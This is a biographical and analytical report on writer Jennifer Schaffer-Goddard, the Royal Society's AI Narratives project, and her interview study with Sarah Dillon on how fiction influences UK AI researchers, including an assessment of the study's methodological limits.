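# Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard and her research on what AI researchers read

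## Education, research at Cambridge and later writing

Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard is a writer and critic who studied at Stanford and the University of Cambridge. She has published essays and reviews in magazines on both sides of the Atlantic, but she comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) because of one paper, "What AI Researchers Read", which she wrote with Sarah Dillon, a Cambridge literature scholar, for the journal *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews*. They drew on interviews with twenty AI researchers in the UK. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you*, Dillon (2022) lists six areas of the field that they found literature influences, including career choice and ethical thinking.

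### A dissertation on Turing

Schaffer-Goddard came to AI through English literature. *MAKE ME FEEL SOMETHING*, a notice for her first book from the literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti, lists two universities for her. At Cambridge she took an MPhil, a research master's degree, in the Faculty of English. She submitted her dissertation, "How to Write a Human: Playing for Affect in Alan Turing's Imitation Game", in June 2016 under the name Jennifer Schaffer.

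Turing, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, set out the imitation game in his 1950 essay "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". As Proudfoot (2024) describes it in *The Turing Test*, a human interrogator holds text conversations with a person and with a computer pretending to be a person, and has to work out which is which.

Turing's imitation game is played entirely in writing, so a student of literature might have something to say about it. The computer wins only if its text passes for a person's, and novelists and playwrights had worked on how to write a believable person long before Turing. "Affect" is the literary scholar's word for feeling, so the title suggests that Schaffer-Goddard took the game to depend on emotional effect as well as on reasoning, though a title is weak evidence of what a paper argues.

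The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published in November 2018, describes the dissertation in one sentence, as unpublished work on the literary influences on Turing's essay. The report calls for more close case studies of how stories have influenced particular researchers or areas of AI, living or historical, and gives the dissertation as an example. By 2016, then, she had already asked about Turing roughly what she and Dillon would later ask about twenty living scientists.

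### The AI Narratives project

The report came out of the AI Narratives project, run jointly by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a University of Cambridge research centre that studies the challenges and opportunities of AI. According to CFI's job notice *Research Assistant (Part Time, Fixed Term)*, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funds the centre, which has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

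The project used "AI narratives" to mean stories about intelligent machines, fictional or non-fictional, and the ways in which people portray and perceive AI through them. Examples include Homer's golden handmaids and a newspaper article about machine learning with a picture of the Terminator at the top. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence explains on its project page that it studied these stories because people imagined such machines long before anyone could build them, so the real ones arrive "pre-loaded with meaning". The Royal Society had a more practical reason, as the project grew out of questions raised in 2016 and 2017, when it brought AI researchers together with members of the public to talk about machine learning. The Royal Society's archived project page, *AI narratives*, traces the common picture of AI as a superhuman intelligence with a body to hundreds of years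 of storytelling.

More than 150 people took part in four workshops in Cambridge and London. The first, on 16 May 2017, was about which stories about intelligent machines are most widespread and where they come from. The second, two weeks later, covered how scientists, officials and the public had talked about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, to see what AI researchers could learn. The third was part of CFI's annual conference on 13 and 14 July 2017, and covered how stories affect the technology itself and the role of the arts and the media. The organisers invited journalists, artists and science communicators to the fourth, on 3 May 2018, to debate the results.

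One of the main conclusions was that storytellers in the English-speaking West tend to give intelligent machines a human shape. The Royal Society report offers several explanations. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other minds in their own image. The imagined machines also often do human jobs, and film needs actors. Machines with human bodies usually have a sex too, in exaggerated form, like the muscle-bound Terminator or the beautiful android Ava in *Ex Machina*. There are exceptions, such as E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people depend on and worship a system that is everywhere and has no body. But the humanoid robot dominates, and the report raises the concern that it draws attention away from duller, existing problems like biased automated decisions and the loss of privacy.

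The workshops also found that popular portrayals of AI tend to be extreme. The hope of much longer lives is paired with the fear that people will lose their humanity, freedom from work with obsolescence, the satisfaction of every desire with people drifting apart, and new means of defence with enslavement or death. Control seems to determine whether a story is hopeful or fearful. A speaker at the first workshop presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control and its loss were a recurring motif in films about AI. The same concern had come up in the Royal Society's public conversations about machine learning.

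According to the report, extreme stories can do damage whether they are too hopeful or too fearful. Over-promising leads to disappointment, and the workshop on older technologies provided an example. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic agency, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and people were still citing the phrase as an inflated claim decades later. Exaggerated fear might bring bad regulation or put people off a useful technology. Some participants, however, thought that fear of nuclear accidents had done some good by pushing people in the industry to build safety into their working culture, which complicates any effort to calm the public about AI.

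Another problem was the lack of diversity in who writes the stories, who appears in them and what kinds of AI they contain. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features. In an advertisement for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, a mother sets the device up to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child. Stories lack diversity partly because studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, and the *Terminator* series has been shaping the public image of AI since 1984. The report also suggested that narrow and biased stories may influence who decides to work in AI. This suggestion is the most relevant to Schaffer-Goddard's research because it concerns the effect of stories on researchers rather than on the public.

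These conclusions summarise discussions among invited experts, and the report states that it is not based on a systematic review of the literature. Its descriptions of the stories are easy to check against the films and books, but its claims about consequences for regulation or research funding are mostly about what could happen. The report also acknowledges that its scope is narrow. In Japan, for example, the stock image of such a machine is Doraemon, a podgy, friendly blue robot cat, rather than the Terminator.

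### Her part in the project, and Dillon's

Schaffer-Goddard presented at the third workshop. The Royal Society lists her among nineteen speakers and gives her affiliation as "University of Cambridge", without a department or post. The others included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Google DeepMind. Dillon also spoke. The report mentions qualitative research from that workshop on how science fiction influences AI researchers, calls for a large follow-up survey, and cites "What AI Researchers Read" in its notes as forthcoming in 2019. The two were probably presenting an early version of the paper. The journal didn't print it until the first issue of its 2023 volume, so at least some of the research probably predates publication by more than five years.

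She was connected with the project as a speaker, and the team cited both her Turing dissertation and her paper with Dillon. She was not on the project team herself. The report names seven members, four from Cambridge and three from the Royal Society, and CFI credits the same seven with writing it.

Dillon was much more involved in the project. She was on its team, spoke at the first, third and fourth workshops, and at the time directed CFI's programme on narratives and justice, a post she no longer holds. According to the Cambridge Faculty of English's *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, she read English at Cambridge, took a master's degree in philosophy and literature at Warwick and a doctorate at Sussex, and taught at the University of St Andrews from 2006 to 2014. She then returned to Cambridge, where she is now Professor of Literature and the Public Humanities.

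Dillon's interest in the subject has outlasted the project. She edited *AI Narratives* (2020), a history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines, with Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two other members of the team. She wrote *Storylistening* (2021), which argues that governments should treat stories as a kind of evidence when they make decisions, with Claire Craig, who had been the Royal Society's chief science policy officer. One of Dillon's current doctoral students uses AI narratives to study the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Dillon is now writing a book on Turing's reading and influences, who include Samuel Butler and George Bernard Shaw. Its subject is close to that of Schaffer-Goddard's dissertation of ten years before. Dillon's faculty page names her earlier collaborations on AI narratives, the history of AI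 and *Storylistening* as the background to the Turing research and does not mention the dissertation, so it is unclear whether the dissertation led to that research.

Agence Eliane Benisti says Schaffer-Goddard's research on the social effects of AI has received "recognition and funding" from the Royal Society, CFI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded to discuss good practice. The public record shows no job title at Cambridge to go with the funding. An agency trying to sell a book has reason to present its author's credentials favourably, but the Royal Society's own report confirms at least the recognition.

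### Criticism

According to the agency's notice, she also spent "several years working in the tech industry", "for better or worse". The notice doesn't include her employer or job. Her criticism has appeared in *The Nation*, an American political and literary magazine, and in *The Baffler*, *The Times Literary Supplement*, *The White Review* and the *New Statesman*, among other publications. She was a finalist for the Krause Essay Prize in 2021.

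Schaffer-Goddard's author page at *The Nation* lists six reviews from April 2020 to November 2022. Four are about literary fiction and its writers: Andrew Martin's short stories, Susan Taubes's novel *Divorcing*, Rachel Kushner's essays and Ling Ma's collection *Bliss Montage*. Another discusses Matthew Salesses's proposals for reforming the creative writing workshop. The earliest is about technology and is the one relevant to this report.

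Schaffer-Goddard reviewed Mary South's first story collection, *You Will Never Be Forgotten*, in The Nation on 16 April 2020, under the title *Ghost Stories From Our Coming Tech Dystopia*. She had read the book a few weeks earlier, when the bars were still full, but wrote about it in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people in isolation had little but their screens to connect them. For years, she writes, people had treated technology as a vice and joked about being addicted to it, but now the social media sites that everyone liked to attack had become a lifeline. This made it hard to keep criticising technology's numbing effect, since people had no other way to talk to their friends.

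Her answer, drawn from South's stories, is that dependence does harm whether or not anyone chose it. In one story, a widow ruined by her husband's medical bills works in a warehouse of lab-grown human bodies, which the company raises for their organs. She grows fond of one and kills him gently with morphine when the company wants him back. In the title story, a woman screens the internet for videos of beheadings and shootings, badly paid work that keeps a search engine usable, and in her free time follows her rapist's movements online. In another, a mother tries to recreate her dead daughter in a second child by restaging every important event of the first one's life. Schaffer-Goddard concedes that this last idea does not strictly need technology, but she thinks it was shaped by technology's promise that one could capture and repeat every action and impulse under perfect conditions.

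She calls this kind of fiction "dystopic realism" and also applies the term to Ling Ma's earlier novel *Severance* and the quieter episodes of *Black Mirror*. It combines the imagination of science fiction, the pace of the realist novel and the bite of satire. South's stories are as gloomy as anything that participants in the AI Narratives workshops objected to, but the technology in them is mostly ordinary (phones, websites, a text message to a wrong number), and some participants hoped that better stories about AI would come from ordinary technology. Schaffer-Goddard does not make this comparison herself.

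Schaffer-Goddard warns in the review that so much grief with so little relief may exhaust readers. But she agrees with South's politics, and in the closing paragraphs she is plainly giving her own opinion as well as South's. She writes that the profit motive leads to machines doing whatever they can, with the human touch left as "an artisanal flourish, a premium feature that must be worth its price", and that individual kindness will not be enough to protect people from this. Throughout, she criticizes the market that determines how people use technology, and the surveillance and inequality that come with it.

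In the review, Schaffer-Goddard writes about automation in general and never mentions artificial intelligence by name. Neither the review nor the proposal for her book gives a view on AI risk, alignment or regulation.

### *Make Me Feel Something*

The book's full title is *Make Me Feel Something: In Pursuit of Sensuous Life in the Digital Age*. The proposal, as Agence Eliane Benisti presents it, starts from the claim that technology is moving people out of their bodies and into their screens, just as physical life on earth becomes more precarious. Investors are pouring money into the metaverse, the industry's name for shared virtual worlds where people would work, play and shop. The proposal describes it as a way to draw people further into a sphere where companies can track and sell what they do. She had expressed the same worry in nearly the same words in the 2020 review, calling the virtual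 landscape commodified and surveilled.

The book adds a focus on the senses. Schaffer-Goddard argues that people have more stimuli than they can take in, yet use touch, taste, sight, scent and sound less and less, which leaves them numb, forgetful and detached. She proposes returning to the senses for both pleasure and knowledge, because she believes sensory experience teaches things that nothing else can. She planned to make the case through cultural criticism, history, reporting and her own story, and the agency compares the result to Jenny Odell's *How to Do Nothing* and John Berger's *Ways of Seeing*.

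The proposal is weakest where it links screens to illness. It describes an epidemic of depression and dissociation as "no surprise" but offers no evidence that a loss of sensory life is responsible. Proposals exist to sell books, and the finished text may argue the point properly.

The agency announced the book for summer 2024 from Ecco, an imprint of HarperCollins. The Nation also describes it as forthcoming, but gives the year as 2025 and adds a second publisher, Hamish Hamilton. It is unclear whether the book is finished, whether it has since come out, or what Schaffer-Goddard does now.

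## How the study was done and the six roles it found for literature

People who think fiction influences science usually tell a story about one inventor and one book. Dillon discusses two of these stories, both about the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, while he was a Royal Air Force officer, though he often gets credit for inventing it in a work of fiction. His fiction did inspire Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to work on a space elevator, which would haul cargo into space without a rocket. Minsky spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California trying to design a pulley for it, but they failed.

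Dillon thinks clear cases of a story leading straight to an invention are very rare, and that many of the famous ones are apocryphal or less simple than they look. She and Schaffer-Goddard wanted a more systematic picture that would include less dramatic kinds of influence. For example, a novel with no ideas an engineer could use might still make a teenager want to work with robots, or give a lecturer an example that every student recognises.

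### Twenty interviews

For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading, in what they call a pilot study. A pilot study uses a small set of interviews to find categories and questions for larger research. It can find examples of an influence and suggest how it works, but it can't measure how common it is. They sorted what they heard into six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of sociotechnical futures (possible future societies and the technology that shapes them). They proposed these areas as the basis of a taxonomy, a standard set of categories that later researchers could test and fill in.

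In each area, the paper presents the new interviews alongside existing evidence, because the subject was fairly new and the authors wanted to bring the scattered research together. This makes the paper more useful as a starting point, but it can also make an area look better supported than the twenty interviews alone would. Some of the older evidence is scientists' public recollections about favourite stories, which are open to the same doubts as the story about Clarke's satellite.

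In her article, Dillon identifies interviewees only by their field, if at all. The fields include network technology, affective computing (getting computers to recognise and respond to emotion) and cognitive robotics, so "AI researcher" was a fairly broad label. She writes "we" throughout without saying who did what, so it is unclear how many interviews Schaffer-Goddard conducted or how much of the analysis was hers.

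### The earlier project, What Scientists Read

The obvious model for the study was What Scientists Read, a project that Dillon had started at St Andrews and ran with Christine Knight, a social scientist, and Pippa Goldschmidt, an astronomer who had become a creative writer. According to the University of Cambridge, scholars had written a great deal about the influence of science on literature, and Dillon wanted to know whether literature also influenced science. She interviewed twenty scientists, according to the podcast directory Podchaser's page for *Novel Thoughts*, a film series that the project inspired. The AI study used the same method and most of the same title and, if Podchaser's figure is right, the same number of interviewees.

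Dillon said the earlier project found many scientists who were more open to qualitative research methods because they valued what they had learned from literature, even though it wasn't literally true. None of the six areas in the AI study is specifically about methods. Perhaps AI researchers, who work mostly with code and mathematics, had less to say about methods, or perhaps Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard counted such answers under research focus.

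The films, also called *Novel Thoughts*, show more clearly the kind of influence Dillon had in mind. Amy Milton, a Cambridge psychologist, read Hubert Selby's *Requiem for a Dream* during her doctorate. Its bleak account of addiction motivated her to finish her thesis on cocaine and go further into research on preventing relapse. Clare Bryant read A. S. Byatt's *Possession*, in which two scholars race to uncover a secret, at a difficult point in her early career. It reminded her how exciting discovery could be and persuaded her to stay in research. Carol Brayne, who now leads public health research at Cambridge, read Charles Dickens and George Eliot as a teenager. Their books showed her what inequality does to people's health, and she decided to become a doctor. All three women credit their reading with influencing their later work, though nobody could trace a drug or a device to any of these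 novels.

### Publication

Most of the AI study's categories were in place years before the paper appeared. In November 2018, the Royal Society report called for a follow-up survey on career choice, research direction, community formation, social and ethical thinking, and science communication. These match five of the paper's six areas in almost the same words. The sixth, the modelling of sociotechnical futures, was not listed separately, though "social" thinking may have been meant to include it.

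The Cambridge Faculty of English also lists a six-page article by Dillon, "On the Influence of Literature on Science", published in the journal *Configurations* in 2018. "What AI Researchers Read" was online by August 2022, when Dillon wrote about it for a London School of Economics blog. It appeared in print on pages 15 to 42 of *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* 48.1, the journal's first issue of 2023. In that issue, McCarty (2023) gives the date as March and marks the paper as open access.

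Willard McCarty, who edits the journal, recommended the paper to a mailing list for digital humanities scholars five days after Dillon's blog post. He was looking there for thorough studies of AI and science fiction. In *AI & SF?* (2022), he wrote that people had remarked on the relationship between the two for decades, yet Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard had found a lack of empirical studies. He described their question as "biographical" and thought they had pursued it rigorously, though as the journal's editor he could be expected to like the paper.

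"Biographical" is a good description of the study, because it is about how reading affected particular people. McCarty was also interested in the larger question of whether AI as a field is always about the future in a way that other sciences are not. He quoted the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque, who defined the aim of AI research as getting machines to act "the way they do in the movies". McCarty suspected that Levesque wasn't joking. Twenty interviews about leisure reading could not settle McCarty's larger question, but they could show how a story influences one researcher's work.

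### Research focus and career choice

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that books can help develop existing research and open up new directions. One interviewee, who worked on network technology, said that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* influenced his team's research when it came out in 1984. In the novel, hackers plug themselves into a shared visual world of data called cyberspace. He said the book didn't give the team their research ideas, but it made them think about a cooler interface.

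This claim is more believable because it is modest. The team already had a research problem, and the novel changed their idea of what using the technology might be like. But the interviewee was recalling events from about thirty years earlier. *Neuromancer* had since become famous, which may have made it easier to remember than any technical papers or rival products the team was also looking at.

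Other evidence supports him to some extent. *Neuromancer* is the best-known example of cyberpunk, science fiction about hackers, networks and powerful corporations. Dillon points to wider evidence that cyberpunk influenced what virtual reality researchers worked on. She singles out *True Names*, a Vernor Vinge novella from shortly before the genre had a name, in which hackers meet in a virtual world. Fiction can easily influence virtual reality research because it can describe in detail what using a machine would be like before anyone has built it.

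An interviewee in affective computing gave a very different example, saying that Agatha Christie's detective stories had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Many of Christie's characters hide what they feel, and the reader has to work out their motives from what they say and do. Someone who wants a computer to recognise emotion has a similar problem, though the novels contain no technology to copy. Christie's influence is hard to check, because the researcher would also have learned about people in many other ways. Still, the example matters for the taxonomy, because a survey that asked only about science fiction, like the one the Royal Society report proposed, would have missed it.

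Literature can influence people's choice of career before they have done any research. One interviewee named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, which deals with robots that can reason and learn. Dillon calls this becoming "the real Susan Calvin", after Asimov's robopsychologist, who works out why robots behave strangely. Nobody had such a job when Asimov created her in the 1940s, so his stories could introduce readers to a profession they would not have heard of elsewhere.

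Dillon also cites *How William Shatner Changed the World*, a television documentary in which scientists and technologists discuss how fiction drew them into their fields. Shatner played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, and a programme about his influence will naturally look for people who credit the series. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's interviews are better evidence here because the two researchers asked about reading in general.

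It is hard to tell from either source whether early reading influenced people's careers. A child who likes machines may well enjoy robot stories and later study robotics without the stories having affected that choice. Dillon suggests that more research on early reading could help initiatives to attract students into science and engineering. If the stories create an interest in the field, giving them to more children could bring new people into it, but if they mostly appeal to children who are already interested, the effect would be small.

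### Colleagues, students and the public

Science fiction also helps hold groups of AI researchers together. People who have read the same books can use examples from them to explain ideas to one another and to their students. For instance, if a class already knows Asimov's stories, a lecturer can mention his three laws of robotics and go straight to the problem of writing rules for a machine.

A major AI research centre in the UK has two communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, a Scottish science fiction writer. One researcher said in an interview that she took the names as a signal that it was important to read these authors. The roboticist's career followed the reading, but this researcher's workplace pointed her to the books. Some of the reading that AI researchers share may therefore result from joining the field, and a newcomer who doesn't know the books could feel left out.

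Researchers also need stories when they talk to people outside the field. Many interviewees discussed this, and their examples here included films as well as books: *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 comedy in which a retired burglar teaches his care robot to help him steal. Members of the public already have such stories in mind when a researcher starts to explain something, so interviewees had to know the stories to communicate, whether or not they liked them. Some said the stories influenced them too.

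Interviewees described two ways of using a familiar story. A researcher can use it to illustrate a point, or begin with it and then explain why it is nothing like the real science. The Royal Society report recommends the second approach and cites Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's paper for it. A speaker might begin with the Terminator, point out that current systems have no such body or intentions, and then explain what they do. The drawback is that each talk that begins with the Terminator also reminds the audience of it. The report criticises British newspapers for constantly using the same picture in articles about AI safety.

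AI researchers have to respond to *Frankenstein*, even though Mary Shelley's creature is made of flesh, because it became the model for stories about creations that turn on their makers. Asimov called the fear of this the "Frankenstein complex". Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", and the *Terminator* films have the same plot, so a researcher who can explain what is wrong with it can respond to all of them.

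### Ethical thinking and possible futures

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard found that fiction helps researchers think about the ethics of their work, including its direction and what it might lead to. The examples of this role have the least to do with robots. One interviewee said that the films of the Soviet director Andrei Tarkovsky offered a way to think about minds that went beyond the philosophical literature. Dillon doesn't name a film, but *Solaris* would fit. A planet's ocean produces a copy of a dead woman from her husband's memories, and he has to decide how to treat her.

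Another interviewee said that Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped cultivate an ethical self-consciousness. The novel is about a doctor's wife who ruins herself trying to live like the heroines of the romances she has read. Flaubert lets the reader share her hopes while making clear where they lead. A researcher might learn from this to distrust an attractive story about their own work, although the interviewee's claim was more general.

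Dillon uses such cases to argue that literature has cognitive as well as emotional value, meaning that people can learn from it. The Tarkovsky example supports her best, because the interviewee compared the films directly with philosophy on the same subject and found something extra in them. The claim about *Madame Bovary* is harder to assess because it concerns a habit of mind, and people are not very good judges of their own ethical habits. Readers can agree with Dillon's practical suggestion without fully accepting either claim. She suggests using literature in teaching so that science students come across ethical questions about their research before they have to deal with them.

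In the sixth area, modelling sociotechnical futures, researchers used fiction to think about the societies their work could help create. They mainly mentioned science fiction, including Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, in which settlers make the planet habitable over generations and argue about how to govern it, and Banks's Culture novels, about a rich interstellar society run by benevolent AIs called Minds. The Royal Society report describes the Culture novels as the most sustained attempt in fiction to imagine government by benevolent AI.

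Dillon explains this by saying that a novel provides a virtual world in which a reader can explore a possible reality in detail. A novel resembles a scientific model in some ways, because the writer assumes a change, such as machines that do all the work, and follows its consequences through politics, families and daily life. A forecast might give a technology's arrival date and its effect on employment, but it would rarely describe what people would do all day, as a novelist has to. The weakness is that the novelist also decides the consequences, and can make the Minds benevolent simply by writing them that way.

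One interviewee saw the life and literature of the Bloomsbury group, the circle of London writers and artists that included Virginia Woolf, as a model for how people might live when they no longer have to work. The example is appealing because the group filled their time with books, painting and conversation, but many of them had private incomes and servants, so other people were still doing the work. Anyone using them as a model for an automated society would have to assume that machines could replace the servants and that everyone would have the income.

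Some of the roles resemble those in Dillon's other research. In *Storylistening*, she and Claire Craig name four functions of stories in public decision-making: offering other points of view, creating collective identities, serving as models and helping people to anticipate the future. Collective identity is much like community formation in the AI study, and models and anticipation together overlap heavily with sociotechnical futures. Because Dillon worked on both projects, it is more likely that each influenced how she described the other than that they reached the same findings independently.

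The areas also overlap within the AI study. Asimov appears in both career choice and community formation, and Banks in both community formation and possible futures. The taxonomy classifies what a researcher does with a story, so the same book can appear in several areas.

### Counting the books

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard also counted the literary works that came up in the interviews. For each work, they recorded the total number of mentions and how many of the twenty interviewees mentioned it.

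An example shows why they needed both counts. Suppose only one enthusiast mentions *Neuromancer*, but does so nine times, while nine people mention *Frankenstein* once each. Both books have nine mentions, but only *Frankenstein* is shared reading. The number of interviewees who mention a book is therefore the better guide to what the group has in common. A high total from only a few people may mean that the book mattered a lot to them, or that the interviewer kept asking about it.

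Neither number measures how a book influenced researchers. Someone who is tired of explaining why AI is nothing like *Frankenstein* adds as much to the novel's count as someone who loved it at fifteen. The count is a better guide to whose stories AI researchers know. Dillon refers to it when she writes that the dominant stories may be mostly by white Anglo-American men.

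## How much the study shows, and what later work adds

A list of the books that AI researchers mention doesn't show which books shaped AI research. A book shaped a piece of work only if the researcher came across it before doing the work and the work went differently as a result. Dillon's two stories about Arthur C. Clarke fail as examples of influence for different reasons. The idea for the communications satellite came from a letter, so there was no story for an engineer to copy.

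Minsky's space elevator is a better example, since the idea did appear in Clarke's fiction. But engineers had proposed space elevators before Clarke wrote about one, so Minsky could have picked up the idea elsewhere. At most, Clarke's story led Minsky to spend six months on the idea, and that work didn't produce a space elevator.

A dated letter establishes where Clarke published his satellite idea, but for most of the milder influences that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard report, the only evidence is the AI researcher's own account.

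### What twenty interviews can support

Twenty people are enough to find the common kinds of influence, but they may well miss the rarer ones. If fiction had changed the research topic of one AI researcher in twenty, a random sample of twenty would include no such researcher about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The sample is also so small that percentages would be nearly useless. If ten of the twenty had said that a book affected their choice of career, the true figure among AI researchers in the UK could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard acknowledge these limits in *What AI researchers read*, where they call the work a "preliminary investigation".

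All twenty also worked in one country. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a review of English-language research on the social effects of science fiction about AI and robots, includes a study suggesting that nationality could matter. In that study, Nathaniel Ming Curran and colleagues compared American and Chinese newspaper coverage of the 2016 match between the AI system AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese papers treated AlphaGo as less of a threat, and Curran and colleagues attributed this partly to a science fiction tradition without stories of an AI apocalypse. Researchers who grew up with that tradition might name different books and describe different effects. Dillon asks for further studies of other demographics, media and sciences.

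The interviews also depend on what people remember and are willing to say. They may exaggerate fiction's influence, because a favourite novel makes a better story about a career than a grant or a vacancy does. They may also understate it. Pintér describes a survey in which Francesca Zoccarato and colleagues asked 194 employees about science fiction as a source of ideas at work. Many did not think it was a legitimate source by their organisation's norms. An AI researcher with the same worry might not mention a novel that influenced them, especially in a technical paper.

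Published papers offer a check that doesn't rely on memory. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) categorizes the uses of science fiction found in the proceedings of CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction. Some are little more than illustration. One paper mentions the film *Minority Report* to explain touchless gestures, and another uses KITT, the talking car from an American television series, to make the point that driverless cars have arrived. Omar Mubin and colleagues, whom Pintér also covers, searched the computing literature for eighteen popular fictional robots and found 121 mentions in 102 papers. The robots came up more in philosophical papers than in technical ones, which fits Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's claim about ethical thinking better than their claim about research focus. Unlike interviews, though, this method misses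 influences that go uncited. A team that wanted a cooler interface after reading *Neuromancer* would have had no reason to cite the novel.

The questions may also have encouraged literary answers. When a literature scholar asks people about their leisure reading, they will look for a book to talk about and may not mention the supervisor or the funding that mattered more. A more neutral interviewer would ask how they chose a research topic and see whether books came up. The earlier evidence that Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard cite is not much stronger. The 2018 dissertation *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* describes the existing studies as scarce and based mostly on scattered oral accounts.

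The study's most serious weakness is probably its lack of a comparison group. If chemists mention Asimov as often as roboticists do, his robot stories can't explain much about who goes into robotics. Surveys of the general public illustrate what comparisons can reveal. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans that Pintér describes, Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI. Paul Brewer and colleagues later found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether Americans supported AI. Fans who followed technology news supported it more, while fans who often discussed technology supported it less. Neither survey proves that films caused the attitudes, but interviews with a handful of fans could not have revealed even these patterns.

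### Gateway or gatekeeper

Dillon's most consequential argument is that the science fiction AI researchers share may help some people enter the field and keep others out. Researchers who have read the same books find it easier to talk to one another and to students, but those books seem to be mostly by white Anglo-American men.

The interviews support the starting point fairly well, since researchers described using shared stories in this way. The count of titles somewhat supports the claim about authors, at least for these twenty people. Dillon writes only that the interviews suggest it "might be the case". Her examples include Mary Shelley and Agatha Christie.

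The rest of the argument is conjecture. It assumes that people from other backgrounds know these books less well or like them less, though readers don't always prefer authors who resemble them. It also assumes that not knowing the books causes these people problems, such as being unable to follow a lecture or feeling that the place is meant for someone else, and that those problems are serious enough to keep some of them out of AI. The experience of the researcher who noticed the communal areas named after Asimov and Banks isn't evidence of this, because she was already in the field.

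Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard spoke only to practising researchers. Anyone put off by the shared reading would have left or never applied, so more interviews of the same kind wouldn't help much. To test the argument, someone would have to find students who considered AI but chose another subject, and ask them why without bringing up books first. Dillon says the question needs further investigation.

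### The survey that nobody seems to have run

The Royal Society took the possibility of exclusion seriously in 2018, when it proposed a large quantitative survey of what AI researchers read and watch. It wanted the survey to provide a basis for using stories in efforts to make the field more diverse. The proposal's wording, that the survey "would evidence the influence" of science fiction, is a little worrying because a fair survey would have to be able to find that the influence was small.

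Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of AI researchers what they read. Pintér's review covers research up to 2025 and has a section on experts, but it includes no such study. Ardra P. Kumar and S. Rukmini came closest to studying future researchers, with 128 engineering students who watched science fiction films and read an article about human-robot interaction. Afterwards, 77.3% of the students expected mechanisation to transform the world by 2030. As Pintér points out, it is unclear what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

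Enough researchers can be found for a larger study. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) took the names of 165,226 authors from AI papers that had appeared online since 2020. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents worked in 92 countries. About 11% of the respondents, or more than 400 people, worked in the UK, over twenty times as many as Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed.

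The questions that O'Donovan and colleagues report cover the benefits and harms of AI, training data, responsibility, research funding and whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, but none is about fiction. The full questionnaire accompanies the team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which is about researchers' values, their visions of AI's future and the role of the public.

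Science fiction came up anyway when the survey asked respondents what worried them most about AI. One respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and the *Terminator* films, and worried instead about people misusing much stupider systems. Another complained that the public sees AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Both used films to explain what AI is not, as did some of Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's interviewees. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer sorting thousands of these answers by hand. Counting the references to fiction in all 3,718 would be an easy first step, and would show how often respondents mention it when nobody has prompted them to think about books.

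A proper survey of reading would still have a problem with self-selection. Only about 4% of the people the UCL team emailed ended up in the analysis, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in the questions were more likely to reply. A questionnaire about novels would probably attract people who like novels. The survey would also need to do more than record who is in the field. In the UCL sample, 81% of respondents were men, but school subjects and hiring could explain that imbalance even if science fiction had no effect.

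### What others have made of the question

McCarty asked his mailing list for studies of AI and science fiction and received three replies within two days (Baker, Royar and Schaffer, 2022, *artificial intelligence and science fiction*). The replies mainly suggested fiction rather than studies. David Baker listed novels and stories, including Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, and Robert Royar added a 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. Henry Schaffer linked to an article about getting the language model GPT-3 to write a paper about itself.

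The paper has had little visible effect on later research. Pintér's review does not cite it, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the six areas. Pintér does cover work on the related question of whether experts and the public really use fiction differently. Scientists often assume that gloomy science fiction frightens the public but can inspire professionals. Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers, calls this assumption an alibi, because it lets experts blame films for people's worries about real risks.

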